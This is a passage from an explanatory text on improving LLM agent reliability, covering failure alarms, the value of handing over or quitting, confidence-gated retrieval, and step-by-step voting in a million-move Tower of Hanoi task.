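which is positive when $p > d/(r+d)$. They recommend estimating the three rates on about 50 tasks before using an alarm. For Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the pilot gave $p = 89\%$, $r = 12\%$ and $d = 56\%$. The failure rate was above the 82% cut-off, and in the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

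Agents are inconsistent even without corrections, so the 56% doesn't measure how much harm the corrections did. If each task had an 11% chance of success on every attempt, a second run without corrections would fail 89% of the tasks the first run solved. Chance also turns failures into successes, so the net change is still meaningful. The condition $p > d/(r+d)$ holds exactly when the agent succeeds more often with corrections than without them, so the pilot could compare those two success rates directly.

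### Intervention advantage

The decision to intervene depends on a comparison between two futures. Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage of an action $i$, given the history $h_t$, as

$$A_i(h_t) = E[U \mid \text{do } i,\, h_t] - E[U \mid \text{continue},\, h_t]$$

where $U$ is the value of the result minus its costs. A forecast of failure describes only the second term. Suppose two runs each have an 80% chance of failure, and a stronger model could take over. In one, the agent has opened the wrong file, and the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time. In the other, the agent has deleted the only copy of the data, and the stronger model would do no better. Taking over adds 70 points to the chance of success in the first run and nothing in the second.

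In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such cases occur. They returned agents based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to the same point in an ALFWorld run and tried three actions from there: continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed along the whole range of risk, so no cut-off could separate them, and recalibration can't help because it leaves their order unchanged.

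The team then trained the same predictor to predict either failure or the value of handing over. The resulting decisions fell short of the best available action by an average of 0.51 with the first target and 0.09 with the second, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1 before costs.

A live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 as the stronger model:

| Policy | Runs handed over | Success rate |
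|---|---|---|
| Hand over when predicted failure risk is high | 48% | 37% |
| Choose by predicted value of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The better policy still earned only 0.03 more per task than quitting every task immediately, because the penalty for failing was as large as the reward for succeeding. The method also needs training data in which somebody has tried the alternatives from the same state, which is possible in a simulator but often not in real work. The advantage nearly disappeared on HotpotQA, where the intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again.

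### Deciding whether to search again

Another intervention is to search for more evidence, which many systems do when confidence is low. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) compared two versions of such a system, one using the model's raw confidence and the other using recalibrated confidence. Both versions answered if confidence was at least 70% and otherwise retrieved more evidence, up to three times. If confidence was still below 70%, they gave no answer.

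To make the comparison fair, Chhikara recorded each model's answer and confidence with no evidence and after each of three retrievals, then applied the rule to the same recordings using each kind of confidence in turn. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another dataset whose questions require several facts. The table shows the percentage of questions that each version of the rule answered correctly and wrongly. Each version left the rest unanswered.

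| Questions and model | Correct, raw | Correct, recalibrated | Wrong, raw | Wrong, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral Small 4 | 42 | 46 | 58 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 79 | 29 | 10 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 61 | 76 | 39 | 19 |
| MuSiQue, Mistral Small 4 | 16 | 3 | 84 | 4 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 29 | 46 | 7 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-235B | 42 | 39 | 54 | 27 |

Recalibration raised overall accuracy on HotpotQA and lowered it on MuSiQue. The models had been overconfident, so after recalibration their confidence less often reached 70%. The extra retrievals produced enough right answers to make up for the unanswered questions on HotpotQA, but not on the harder MuSiQue, where Mistral answered only 7% of the questions after an average of 2.9 retrievals.

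Whether this is a loss depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Overall accuracy gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses at least half a point, recalibration improves the scores of all three models on MuSiQue too, leaving aside the resources used for retrieval.

Neither version did as well as a system that ignored confidence, always retrieved three times and then answered. That system got 83% to 89% right on HotpotQA and 55% to 62% on MuSiQue. Retrieval was unusually helpful here because Chhikara built the evidence from passages known to contain the answer, mixed with distracting ones. On average, a retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time.

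A model's confidence in its current answer doesn't show which questions would benefit from another retrieved passage, because the passage may not improve an answer the model is unsure of and may correct one it is fairly sure of. Chhikara fitted the recalibration to answers given without evidence, and after three retrievals it was less accurate than raw confidence for all three models.

### Voting on every step

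One can make each step more reliable before the agent acts on it, instead of rescuing whole runs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets one move in a thousand wrong would almost certainly fail within the first 10,000 moves.

The system gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one reply had $k$ more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the call for the next move.

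The effect of $k$ follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $a^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, where $a = p/(1-p)$ is the odds that a vote is right. This is true of every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

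$$\frac{a^k}{a^k+1}$$

For $s$ steps with independent errors, the chance of a perfect run is

$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\frac{a^k}{a^k+1}\right)^s$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per vote, the chance of completing the million moves is practically zero when the required lead $k$ is 1, 35% when it is 2 and 99.9% when it is 3. At $k=3$, a step usually needs three votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to $s \ln s$.

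Voting works well here because the steps are small. If each call produced 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, only 0.004% of replies would be entirely correct, and the system would need an enormous number of samples before any two replies agreed.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Replacing a discarded reply takes one more call, so the system can act on signs of trouble too weak to justify stopping a whole run. With these rules and $k=3$, it completed all the moves without an error.

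The formula holds only if repeated samples don't share the same mistake. If the model gives the right answer at a step 40% of the time and otherwise repeats one wrong answer, voting with $k=3$ picks the right answer 23% of the time. Raising $k$ lowers that percentage, and one such step is enough to ruin the run. The experiment came close to this problem. When the researchers kept long and badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong at many more steps than independent errors would produce. Even when they discarded those replies, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

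The method also requires knowing in advance how to divide the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, a known strategy gives one right answer for each step, and a few lines of text describe everything the next step needs. The researchers have begun using voting to choose the division itself, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

A coding agent rarely has these advantages. Its next step may depend on the result of the last one, and two good patches with different wording would count as votes for different answers. Voting also can't correct a misunderstanding that most samples share, such as the misreading of the request about 29 February birthdays.
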